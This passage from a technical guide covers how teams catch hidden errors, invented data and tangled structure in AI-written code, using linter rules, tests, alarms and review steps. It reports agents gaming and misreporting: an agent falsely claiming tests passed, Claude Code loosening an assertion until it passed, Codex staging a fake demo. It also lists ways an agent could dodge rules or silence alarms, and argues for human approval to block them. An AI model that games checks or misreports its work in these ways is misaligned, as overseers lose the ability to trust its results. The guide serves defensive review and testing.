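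The barriers also had failures. In *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), Meiklejohn lists later barriers, including a check that refuses to upload code unless the tests have run since the last commit. The agent had claimed that the tests passed when the only recent run was from a different branch. A barrier against editing branches that had already merged took four attempts to write. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), Meiklejohn describes an automatic gate that approved the paperwork for every change and missed every real bug. During an outage that left the whole app blank, the gate blocked the return to an earlier version, which Meiklejohn had to restore by hand.

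## How to set automatic checks, tests and alarms

An automatic check, like Meiklejohn's gate, catches only what it measures. An agent that keeps working until a check passes may also find a way to pass it without fixing the fault. A team therefore needs several kinds of check. Static rules come first because they take seconds and don't require running the program. Tests are slower but run the code and check what it does. Alarms monitor the live service for faults that the static rules and tests missed.

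### Rules for error handlers

Three common tools detect many of the patterns described in the earlier sections. Ruff and Pylint check Python, and ESLint checks JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Pattern | Ruff | Pylint | ESLint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare handler (`except:`) | E722 | `bare-except` | – |
| Broad handler (`except Exception`) | BLE001 | `broad-exception-caught` | – |
| Handler that does nothing | S110, S112 | – | `no-empty` |
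| New error that drops the original | B904 | `raise-missing-from` | `preserve-caught-error` |
| High cyclomatic complexity | C901 | `too-complex` | `complexity` |
| Copied blocks | – | `duplicate-code` | – |
| Banned imports | TID251 | – | `no-restricted-imports` |

ESLint has no rule for bare or broad handlers because a JavaScript `catch` always catches everything. Pylint's broad-handler rule is now W0718, but older guides, such as Klocwork's *Broad except*, list it under its previous number, W0703.

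The first four rows target hidden errors. A team should use these rules together, because each is easy to get around. For example, Astral's *bare-except (E722)* accepts `except Exception` in place of a bare handler. Devereaux, whose code had failed this rule, offers `except Exception: pass` as a better form, but it still hides nearly every error. BLE001 would flag that version, but Kitaev notes in *[flake8-blind-except] Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None* that it doesn't flag bare handlers.

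Logging provides another way out. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* recommends logging an exception instead of ignoring it, and according to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, that rule permits a broad handler if it logs the full error. The version of the shop's function that logs a warning and returns zero breaks BLE001. An agent can satisfy the rule by changing `warning` to `exception`:

```python
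    except Exception:
        logger.exception("Shipping price lookup failed")
        return Decimal("0")
```

The log entry is more useful now, but customers still get free delivery throughout an outage. Pylint's `broad-exception-caught` flags broad handlers even when they log the exception, so it is worth running alongside Ruff.

The other rules have loopholes too. B904 accepts `from None`, which leaves the original error out of the error report. ESLint's `no-empty` accepts an error handler that contains only a comment. zaki3mymy's list of Ruff rules also includes S113, which flags web requests without a time limit, like the one Devin wrote for CrewAI. An agent could satisfy S113 by setting a limit of an hour.

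### Limits on structure and imports

A complexity limit checks for tangled structure. The default is 10 in Ruff and 20 in ESLint. An agent can meet either limit by splitting a function at arbitrary places, just as it can lower an erosion score, so someone should still read the resulting code.

Pylint's `duplicate-code` reports four or more similar lines only when the copies are in different files, so it would miss the seven pairs of branches inside `main()` in SlopCodeBench's `forge` program. jscpd also finds copies within a file and supports many languages. Renaming a few variables may hide a copy from either tool.

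An import ban is the only rule in the table aimed at fake data. In Ruff's settings, it looks like this:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"unittest.mock".msg = "Test doubles belong in tests/."
"tests".msg = "Production code must not import test data."

[tool.ruff.lint.per-file-ignores]
"tests/**" = ["TID251"]
```

The check now fails if the checkout page imports its pickup points from `tests/`. An agent can get around it by copying the invented addresses into the production file. The check also can't catch an invented price of $7.90, because the code doesn't import that price.

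### Blocking only new violations

A team that turns these rules on in an old codebase may get thousands of warnings, too many to fix safely all at once. The team can accept the existing violations for now and block new ones.

bmos (2025) proposed this for Parsons, an open-source Python library. Nine places in the code broke BLE001, and bmos did not know which exceptions they needed to catch. The proposal marked each with a `noqa` comment, which makes Ruff ignore that line, and left the rule active for future code. The project closed the proposal without merging it, but the method works for other Ruff rules too. The command `ruff check --add-noqa` adds the comments automatically. ESLint can record existing violations in a separate file with `--suppress-all`.

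This method works poorly for complexity, because a function with a `noqa` comment can keep growing without triggering a warning. In `forge`, a comment added to `main()` at the first checkpoint would have hidden all of its later growth. A better check stores each function's current complexity and rejects any change that raises it above both the stored value and the general limit.

An agent can easily get past any rule by adding a comment that turns it off. The server that checks pull requests should block any change that adds a `noqa`, `pylint: disable` or `eslint-disable` comment, or that edits the rule settings, until a person approves it. The agent must not be able to give that approval itself.

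### What static rules miss

This handler passes every rule in the table:

```python
    except requests.RequestException:
        return Decimal("0")
```

The handler names a specific exception and isn't empty, but it still makes delivery free during an outage. A custom Semgrep rule could list every handler that returns a fixed value. The list would include legitimate fallbacks, and an agent could evade the rule by setting the value before the `try` block and returning it afterwards. The list would therefore help a reviewer decide where to look, but it is too crude to block changes. A test has to make a lookup fail to show what the caller receives when that happens.

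### A missing key that the tests did not notice

A test can miss a silent fallback if it replaces the wrong part of the program. Bob (2026), in *Tests passed. Production silently degraded*, describes a program that asks an AI model to suggest features for a planned app. (Bob appears to be an AI agent with its own blog.) The program contacts the model through OpenRouter, a service that requires a key. Simplified, the code and its test looked like this:

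```python
def generate_features(spec):
    if not os.environ.get("OPENROUTER_API_KEY"):
        return GENERIC_FEATURES
    return call_model(spec)

def test_features_fit_the_product(mocker):
    mocker.patch("generator.call_model", return_value=["streaks"])
    assert generate_features(SPEC) != GENERIC_FEATURES
```

Bob's main program loads five keys from a configuration file when it starts. In production the script ran on its own, without those keys, so it always used the fallback. For a habit-tracking app, it returned `create_item`, `read_items`, `update_item` and `delete_item` when it should have suggested features such as streaks and reminders, and it reported no error.

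Bob writes that the mock bypassed the check for a key, but in the published code that check comes before the mocked call. Without a key, the function would return the generic list and the test would fail. The test could pass only in an environment that had a key, perhaps because the main program had started it. No test covered the production environment.

Bob's repair looks for the key in the right place but still returns the generic list silently if it finds none. It would be safer to raise an exception and test for it:

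```python
def test_missing_key_is_an_error(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.delenv("OPENROUTER_API_KEY", raising=False)
    with pytest.raises(MissingKey):
        generate_features(SPEC)
```

This catches the hidden error wherever the test runs, because the test removes the key first. The program should also check its key at startup in production. An agent could satisfy a simple check with a placeholder key, like the one in DAPLab's journal app, so the startup check should make one real request with the key.

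Bob recommends that every fallback log a warning, have its own test and produce output that is obviously wrong. The first two suggestions suit almost any program. Obviously wrong output can work in an internal tool, but a shop can't show its customers a nonsensical price.

### How agents write test doubles

Agents add test doubles more often than other contributors. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Agents had signed 48,563 of the commits, including 11,035 that changed tests. Of those 11,035, 36% added a test double, compared with 26% of the test-changing commits without an agent's signature.

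The difference is smaller within individual projects. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits and enough test changes to compare, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits, it was 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes consider negligible. They identified test doubles by names such as `mock` and `fake` and did not judge whether the tests needed them, so their study can't establish that agents use too many. The study also suggests that a written rule may not be enough to limit mocks. One project's instruction file forbade mocks except for AI models, yet two of the five agent commits that added mocks there seemed to have nothing to do with AI models.

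*Executable but Unfaithful*, from October 2026, measured how good such test doubles are. The researchers prepared 165 test suites for code from real Java and Python projects, removed the test doubles and the assertions about how the code used them, and asked six models and three agents to restore both. The agents could run the tests and correct their work. All three agents, including Claude Code, ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results don't show how Claude models perform as agents.

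The researchers then planted faults in the code, such as a repeated call to another component, a missing call or a wrong argument. They kept only faults that the original assertions about these calls had caught and the other assertions had missed. The restored suites that passed on the correct code caught these shares of them:

| System | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 88.8% |
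| Qwen3.7-Max | 72.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek | 70.7% | 89.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 60.0% | 81.9% |

On Java, DeepSeek's tests passed 44% of the time when it worked alone and 71% to 89% when it worked through an agent. But the agents' tests did not catch more faults. On Python, all three agents caught fewer than DeepSeek did alone. The Java comparison is less clear, because the table covers only passing suites and the agents' additional passes may have come from harder tasks. The researchers also hid the code of the real components, which made the task harder than it is in many projects.

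In Zipkin, a program for tracing requests, the coding agent Claude Code got a test to pass by weakening it. The original test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", so the test passed but could no longer detect a third call.

Missing or weakened assertions were the agents' most common fault, affecting about two-thirds of the faulty Java suites and four-fifths of the faulty Python ones. The paper reports 660 failures, but that number is 165 tasks multiplied by four systems. The published percentages for the agents are consistent with as few as 92 faulty suites. When the researchers doubled the time limit from five minutes to ten, more tests passed, but the test doubles were no more faithful to the originals.

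### Testing against the real service

A contract test checks whether the real service still behaves as the mocks assume:

```python
def test_carrier_still_quotes_a_price():
    reply = requests.get(
        PRICE_URL,
        params={"postcode": "10115", "weight": 800},
        timeout=5,
    )
    reply.raise_for_status()
    assert Decimal(str(reply.json()["price"])) > 0
```

Unlike the mocked tests, this one fails if the delivery company renames the `price` field. The shop should run it every night and before each release. Running it on every pull request would let an outage at the delivery company block unrelated work.

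This test checks only the delivery company's reply. To catch fake data, the shop should also call `get_shipping_price` against the real service for two very different parcels and compare the results with the company's price list, because a single hard-coded price can't match both.

Where real requests are expensive or slow, recorded replies are the next best option. A tool such as VCR.py saves the service's replies during one test run and replays them in later ones. A recording contains details that an invented mock may lack, but it goes out of date, so the team needs to replace it regularly.

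An agent can pass these tests by preventing them from running. For example, it can make a test skip when no key is available, and many test tools still report success. The nightly job should treat a skipped test as a failure. An agent could also edit a recording, so a job that the agent can't change should make the recordings.

Even a convincing demonstration may be fake if the agent controls the environment. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find the commit that had introduced a bug. Codex supplied a video in which the feature worked before that commit and failed after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and got a different result. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

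### Breaking the connection on purpose

Fault injection means making a dependency fail deliberately to see what the program does. For the shipping price, one test can cover several failures:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("reply", [
    {"exc": requests.ConnectTimeout},
    {"status_code": 503},
    {"json": {}},
    {"json": {"price": "unknown"}},
])
def test_no_price_raises_an_exception(requests_mock, reply):
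    requests_mock.get(PRICE_URL, **reply)
    with pytest.raises(ShippingPriceUnavailable):
        get_shipping_price("10115", 800)
```

The sound version of the function passes this test because it handles all four failures. The version that returns zero and the version that returns $7.90 both fail, as does the narrow handler that no static rule flagged.

An agent could pass the test by raising the right exception here and catching it in the checkout code, which then charges nothing. The team should therefore repeat the experiment on a test copy of the whole service by blocking its connection to the delivery company, placing an order and checking what the customer sees. Deliberately breaking something can also test the checks themselves, which is how Wu discovered the 67 empty checks.

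### Random tests and mutation tests

Luu prefers randomly generated tests to hand-written ones. Luu's former employer, the chip company Centaur, ran mostly newly generated tests around the clock on about 1,000 machines, and fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. Centaur also had as many test engineers as designers, so random testing doesn't explain the whole result. Luu reports that in most projects, random tests written by AI models find real bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026, the models still missed basic cases unless a person directed them.

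The shop can use Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, to replace the fixed price in its mock:

```python
@given(st.decimals(min_value=0, max_value=500, places=2))
def test_returns_whatever_the_carrier_quotes(price):
    with requests_mock.Mocker() as carrier:
        carrier.get(PRICE_URL, json={"price": str(price)})
        assert get_shipping_price("10115", 800) == price
```

A function that always returns $7.90 now fails almost immediately. An agent could get around this by narrowing the range of prices, so a reviewer should look closely at any change to the range.

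Testing with random replies from the delivery company would also show that the sound version of the function accepts some invalid prices. Python's `Decimal` accepts the text `NaN` ("not a number"), so a reply with that price raises no exception. The function also accepts negative prices.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect mistakes in the code. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they would probably miss a similar mistake in that line. PIT does this for Java and Cosmic Ray for Python.

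General tools don't always make the changes that matter most. *Executable but Unfaithful* uses custom-designed faults because ordinary assertions often caught the tools' changes before the tests reached the assertions under study. A developer can make such changes by hand, for example by replacing `raise ShippingPriceUnavailable(postcode) from error` with `return Decimal("0")`. At least one test should then fail. If none does, a later change could hide the error unnoticed.

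Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for each change it makes to the code. With 300 changes and a 20-second test suite, it takes 100 minutes, so most teams will want to limit it to recently edited files. An agent can raise the mutation score by writing tests that check for whatever the code does now, even if it returns an invented price. The expected values should therefore come from outside the code, for example from the price list.

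None of these tests detects tangled structure, but they make it safer to repair because they can show when a change to the structure has also changed the result.

### How to set an alarm for fallbacks

Some failures occur only in the live service, so the code should count every fallback. The flat-rate version of the shop's checkout already does this with `flat_rate_orders.increment()`. The team then has to decide how many fallbacks should trigger an alarm.

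Suppose the shop receives 2,000 orders an hour and normally uses the flat rate for 0.1% of them, because an occasional request fails. A five-minute window contains about 167 orders, so the expected number of fallbacks is 0.17. If failures are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* fallbacks when the expected number is *m*:

```text
P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

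m = 2,000 ÷ 12 × 0.001 = 0.167

chance of three or more = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 0.00068
false alarms per day    = 288 windows × 0.00068  = 0.20
```

An alarm at three fallbacks would therefore go off by chance about every five days. At four, the chance of a false alarm in each window falls to 0.000028, or about one every four months. In a full outage, a fallback occurs every 1.8 seconds, so the count reaches three in about five seconds and four in about seven. Both take another five seconds if each request has to time out first. Four is the better threshold because it avoids most of the false alarms and delays detection by only about two seconds.

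These figures assume separate windows, such as 12:00 to 12:05 and 12:05 to 12:10. Many monitoring systems instead continuously count the last five minutes, which also catches clusters that fall across two windows. An alarm set at three fallbacks would then go off falsely about every two days, and one set at four about once a month.

The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. Real failures often come in bursts, because a single network problem affects every order placed while it lasts. A ten-second interruption would produce five or six fallbacks and set off either alarm. Before choosing a threshold, the team should check how often the past month's counts would have exceeded it. It should also repeat the calculation for quiet hours, because at 50 orders an hour even a full outage takes almost five minutes to produce four fallbacks.

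The five-minute alarm is slow to detect a partial failure. If the fallback rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, each five-minute window contains 1.7 fallbacks on average, and the alarm takes about an hour to go off. A second alarm at ten fallbacks an hour would nearly always catch this increase within the first full hour, which would contain 20 fallbacks on average. At the normal average of two an hour, it would give a false alarm only about once every two and a half years.

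An alarm limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. If the code charged nothing during an outage but counted each fallback, the shop would lose about $32 before the fourth fallback triggered the alarm. If the staff took another ten minutes to respond, the shop would lose about $2,700 more, which is still far less than the $48,000 a three-hour outage would cost.

### Failures that nobody counts

The counter detects a hidden error only if the code admits that something failed. An agent could silence the alarm by catching the failure earlier and returning $7.90. The checkout would never see an exception, and the counter would stay at zero, as it would on a good day. The shop therefore needs some alarms that don't depend on the error handler:

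- Compare orders with real replies. If the shop takes 2,000 orders an hour, the delivery company should send about 2,000 prices, or fewer if the shop saves and reuses them. The count should come from the network equipment or the delivery company's own records, because an agent editing the order service can't change those.
- Request a price for a known parcel every few minutes, through the same code that customers use, and compare it with the price list. Using several parcels in rotation makes it harder for a constant to pass.
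- Watch for a price that becomes unusually common. If $7.90 normally accounts for 3% of orders and suddenly accounts for 60%, someone should find out why. This won't expose a constant that was there from the start.
- Raise an alarm when an expected result doesn't arrive. For a nightly backup, that means checking for a new file that someone can restore, because a job can report success without saving anything.

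The first three can reveal fake data as well as hidden errors. None of them detects tangled structure, which has no visible effect on a service that is working correctly.

Someone should test the alarms once a month by blocking the delivery company's connection in the test copy and confirming that a message reaches the person on duty. An agent with access to the alarm settings could raise the threshold until the messages stop, so changes to those settings need the same human approval as changes to the static rules.

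## How to review an AI-written change

Automatic checks can't detect a surcharge that an agent invented, or a new function that does the same job as an existing one with a different name. A person has to check for both before the merge, but public repositories often show no sign that anyone did.

### How much human review agents' changes get

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev collection, all in repositories with at least 100 stars, and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other researchers sometimes misquote this figure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, for example, give it as the share without human review, but it is the share without any review, by a person or an AI. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, so about 84% had no visible human involvement.

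The data don't record approvals made without a comment, so a maintainer may have read the code even where no review appears. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks" as human reviews, so a recorded review doesn't prove that someone read the code carefully.

Human-written pull requests also get little visible review from people. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. Only 28.9% of agent pull requests in those repositories had no recorded review, but 74% had none in the other repositories, which raised the overall share to 61.4%.

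People review agents' code differently from code written by humans. In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% of those on human pull requests. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations.

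### What reviewers comment on

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests by topic. The largest group, 38.5%, were about what the code does and whether its logic is right. Another 14% asked for simpler or less redundant code, 11.4% were about documentation, and 10.3% were about style.

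The model agreed with a human reader on 79% of a test sample, so the smaller shares are approximate. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention excluding comments by AI reviewers, which made up most of the comments that Duma and colleagues studied. Haider and Zimmermann's twelve topics don't include error handling or invented data, so their results can't show how often reviewers notice either.

### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

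Many rejected pull requests failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, read 600 rejected agent pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible:

| Reason | Pull requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human attention | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicated another pull request | 142 | 25% |
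| Failed automatic builds or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect code | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete code | 15 | 3% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

Abandonment and duplication account for two-thirds of these rejections, while reviewers identified incorrect or incomplete code in only 6%. Some of the abandoned changes may also have been faulty, but nobody examined them closely enough to record any faults.

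Other studies also found that maintainers often reject pull requests without explaining why. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found no stated reason for 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. The share was 69.0% for agents' pull requests and 62.4% for humans'. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that projects rejected 46.4% of the bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. In a sample of 306 rejected fixes, about half had no clear reason for rejection. The most common identifiable reason was inactivity, at 17.3%, partly because Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without a response.

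A rejection rate is a poor measure of the quality of an agent's code because it depends heavily on whether anyone wanted the change and had time to read it.

### Why passing tests is not enough to merge

Maintainers' judgements are more informative when someone asks for them directly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

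The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. For this adjustment, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without revealing who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would report 50%. With so few human-written changes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

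Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human contributor normally can. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. METR's own staff had earlier reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, but METR cautions against comparing the two results directly.

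*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes an attempt to automate this kind of judgement. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging each solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Other solutions earn points for qualities such as readability, and an AI model judges some of these qualities.

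In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This score can't be compared with the June results, which come from a different version of the benchmark. It also doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's changes, because in the first version an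 acceptable solution could lose points for style.

METR recorded maintainers' decisions on each change, while FrontierCode measures how well a change meets requirements that maintainers wrote in advance. FrontierCode's method can test many more models, but it can miss a fault that no maintainer thought to list.

### An example to review

Suppose the shop signs up another delivery company, East, and an agent opens a pull request with the description "Adds East delivery prices. All tests pass." This is the whole change:

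```diff
+EAST_FUEL_SURCHARGE = Decimal("1.35")
+
-def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams):
+def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams, east=False):
+    if east:
+        try:
+            response = requests.get(
+                EAST_URL,
+                params={"postcode": postcode, "weight": weight_grams},
+                timeout=5,
+            )
+            response.raise_for_status()
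+            price = Decimal(str(response.json()["price"]))
+        except Exception:
+            logger.exception("East price lookup failed")
+            price = Decimal("0")
+        return price + EAST_FUEL_SURCHARGE
     try:
         response = requests.get(
             PRICE_URL,

+def test_east_price(requests_mock):
+    requests_mock.get(EAST_URL, json={"price": "6.00"})
+    price = get_shipping_price("10115", 800, east=True)
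+    assert price == Decimal("7.35")
```

The new test passes, and the function's complexity stays far below 10. Ruff doesn't flag the broad handler because it logs the error, though Pylint would. The change still contains one example each of tangled structure, a hidden error and fake data, and a reviewer can find all three in seven steps.

### Step 1: limit the size of the change

A reviewer can't follow every value and every failure through thousands of lines. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites 2015 research in which the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. Ehsani and colleagues found that rejected agent pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones. One maintainer in their sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

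Nakashima and colleagues found eight pull requests that maintainers or authors had closed for being too large, all by agents and seven of them by Claude Code. This is weak evidence that only agents submit oversized changes, because the sample contained 545 agent pull requests but only 109 human ones. Even if people were just as likely to submit them, there would be a 20% chance of finding none among the human pull requests.

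None of these studies establishes a safe number of lines. A practical rule is that each pull request should change one behaviour and be short enough to read in one sitting. A line limit alone is easy to get around, because an agent can split a large change into five pieces that make sense only together. The East change adds 20 lines for one purpose, so it passes this step.

### Step 2: ask what the change should reuse

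Before reading the new code closely, the reviewer should search the repository for code that already does the same job. Such code is often outside the lines that the pull request shows. Farrag checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. In one case, a reviewer of documentation written by an agent pointed out a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched.

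Such comments were more common in larger repositories. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds that a comment named something outside the change by 1.35. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need for wider knowledge isn't specific to agents. The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because Farrag's software missed many references. The software also can't count cases where a reviewer should have mentioned an existing function but didn't know about it.

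In the East change, this step finds the tangled structure. The agent copied the request code and put it behind a new `if` in a function that belonged to another company. A third company would add another copy. The reviewer should ask the agent to move the existing request and error handling into a shared helper:

```python
def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams):
    return fetch_quote(PRICE_URL, postcode, weight_grams)

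def get_east_price(postcode, weight_grams):
    return fetch_quote(EAST_URL, postcode, weight_grams)
```

### Step 3: follow one real request from input to output

The reviewer should choose a real case and work out what the code does with it, noting the source of every value that affects the result. This takes longer than skimming the code, but it exposes plausible numbers that have no source.

For an 800-gram parcel to postcode 10115, East quotes $6.00, the code adds $1.35, and the customer pays $7.35. But East's price list gives $6.00 as the full price, including fuel. The $1.35 is fake data, because nobody at the shop asked for a surcharge and the agent can't give a source for the figure.

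The test can't reveal this, because the agent wrote it to expect $7.35.

### Step 4: read every error handler and default

The reviewer should apply the earlier questions about fallbacks to each exception handler and default value. In Python, searching the change for `except`, `or`, `get(` and default arguments finds most of the places to check.

The East change hides errors because its handler catches every exception and sets the shipping price to zero. If East's service goes down, customers will pay only the invented surcharge of $1.35. An alarm for orders with free delivery would not go off, because the surcharge keeps the delivery price above zero. With the shared helper from step 2, a failed lookup would raise `ShippingPriceUnavailable` instead.

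The other default, `east=False`, is harmless because existing callers still get the same prices as before. A reviewer who objects to every default will waste time on cases like this one.

### Step 5: ask for evidence from a real run

The evidence should match the kind of change. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, look for four such matches:

| What changed | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| A requirement | A sign that the result meets it |
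| The behaviour of the whole system | A test of the system from end to end |
| A connection between components | A test of the components together |
| The logic of one function | A test of that function |

Dautovi and Wu also built software to judge these matches automatically, but it isn't reliable enough to use. It agreed with human labels 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of match, below the 80% minimum they had set. Their two human raters rarely agreed more than they would have by chance. Their comparison of agents with people is therefore weak evidence, but a reviewer can still use the four questions.

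The East change connects to an outside company, and its only test replaces that company with a mock. The reviewer should ask for a log of a real request and reply, and for the price shown on the checkout page, both from a run after the agent's last edit. Comparing that price with the price list would reveal the surcharge again.

FrontierCode also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, a check any reviewer can copy. A test meant to check the change should fail there. The East test fails there because the old code has no `east` argument, so this check can't detect an invented expected value.

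The agent's description of a change is not evidence of what the code does. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, and these took 3.5 times as long to merge. Warning signs that are quick to spot include an empty change, a very short description of a lot of code, and leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

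### Step 6: check what the agent deleted

The reviewer should make one pass through the pull request reading only the removed lines. In production code, the reviewer should look for removed checks of permissions, weights and prices, and any removed line that raised an exception. In tests, the reviewer should look for deleted assertions, looser conditions and new markers that make a test skip. Reviewers encounter such problems in practice. About 10% of the comments that Haider and Zimmermann sorted were about reverting a change or restoring something.

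When an agent moves code to another file, a reviewer can easily miss a deleted line, because the diff shows the whole block as removed from one file and added to the other. `git diff --color-moved` marks moved lines in a different colour, so a line deleted during the move stands out.

The East change deletes only the old first line of the function, so this step finds nothing. The step would matter if the agent had also removed the test for a broken connection.

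### Step 7: decide who will own the code

Before merging a change, the team should name someone who can explain it without asking the agent and who will maintain it afterwards, including answering the alarm when East's prices stop arriving. If nobody is willing, the team shouldn't merge the change.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that developers feel less ownership of code when agents work more independently, but the agents' terms of service make the user legally responsible for that code. Many open-source projects have responded with their own policies. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and remain accountable.

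The reviewer should know the surrounding code. Farrag cites a 2016 study in which the share of reviewers without expertise in a module was strongly related to defects after release. Choosing the reviewer before the agent starts also helps, since many agent pull requests fail for lack of review.

### What an AI reviewer can add

A team could have an AI carry out some of these steps. To judge whether that works, the team needs to know what share of real faults the AI finds and how often it objects to sound code. Published figures usually cover only one of these. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but the estimate comes without a false-alarm rate.

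*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) has the nearest equivalent to a false-alarm rate. It had agents review five correct pull requests and fix any problems, 25 times per model. The right response was to leave the code alone:

| Model | Left the code alone | Edited it needlessly | Removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

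When the same models were also told that an automatic rule checker had found nothing wrong, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The instruction to fix the code probably encouraged edits, and five pull requests are a small sample. A reviewer that can only comment would also do less damage. Still, these results are a good reason not to let an AI reviewer edit code unless it has a specific fault to correct.

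Comments from AI reviewers are often of little use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 agent pull requests that projects had closed after review by AI alone, and 12 of the 13 AI reviewers averaged less than 60% useful comments. Across the whole study, projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Human review may not have caused this difference, because maintainers are more likely to spend time on changes they already want.

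Even moderate error rates can make a reviewer's warnings hard to use. Suppose 9 of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags a third of them but also flags 20% of the 91 sound changes. It will produce 3 correct warnings and about 18 false ones, and miss 6 faulty changes. A developer who learns that only one warning in seven is real may start to ignore the warnings.

A second reviewer from another model family might help, because models from the same company may share blind spots. If its mistakes were completely independent of the first reviewer's, it would find a third of the remaining 6 faults, raising the total from 3 to 5, and add about 15 false alarms. If it had the same blind spots, it would find none of the remaining faults. These numbers are illustrative, and the studies above don't show which case is closer to reality.

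A team can compare two reviewers on its own code by taking 40 sound changes, planting a known fault in half of them, such as an error silently returned as zero or an invented surcharge, and having both reviewers check all 40. The team can then count how many faults each reviewer finds, how many of those the other misses, and how often each objects to sound code.

### When agents write more than people can read

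An engineer who merges eight times as much code as before doesn't have time to follow a real request through every change. If the team requires it anyway, changes will wait in a queue or people will approve them without reading them.

The usual reply is that a team doesn't have to review everything equally. Suppose that agents open 40 pull requests a day and the team has four hours for review. Divided equally, each change gets six minutes, which is too short for the seven steps. The team could instead divide the time by risk:

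| Type of change | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, payments, permissions or stored data | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Other features that customers use | 10 | 8 | 80 |
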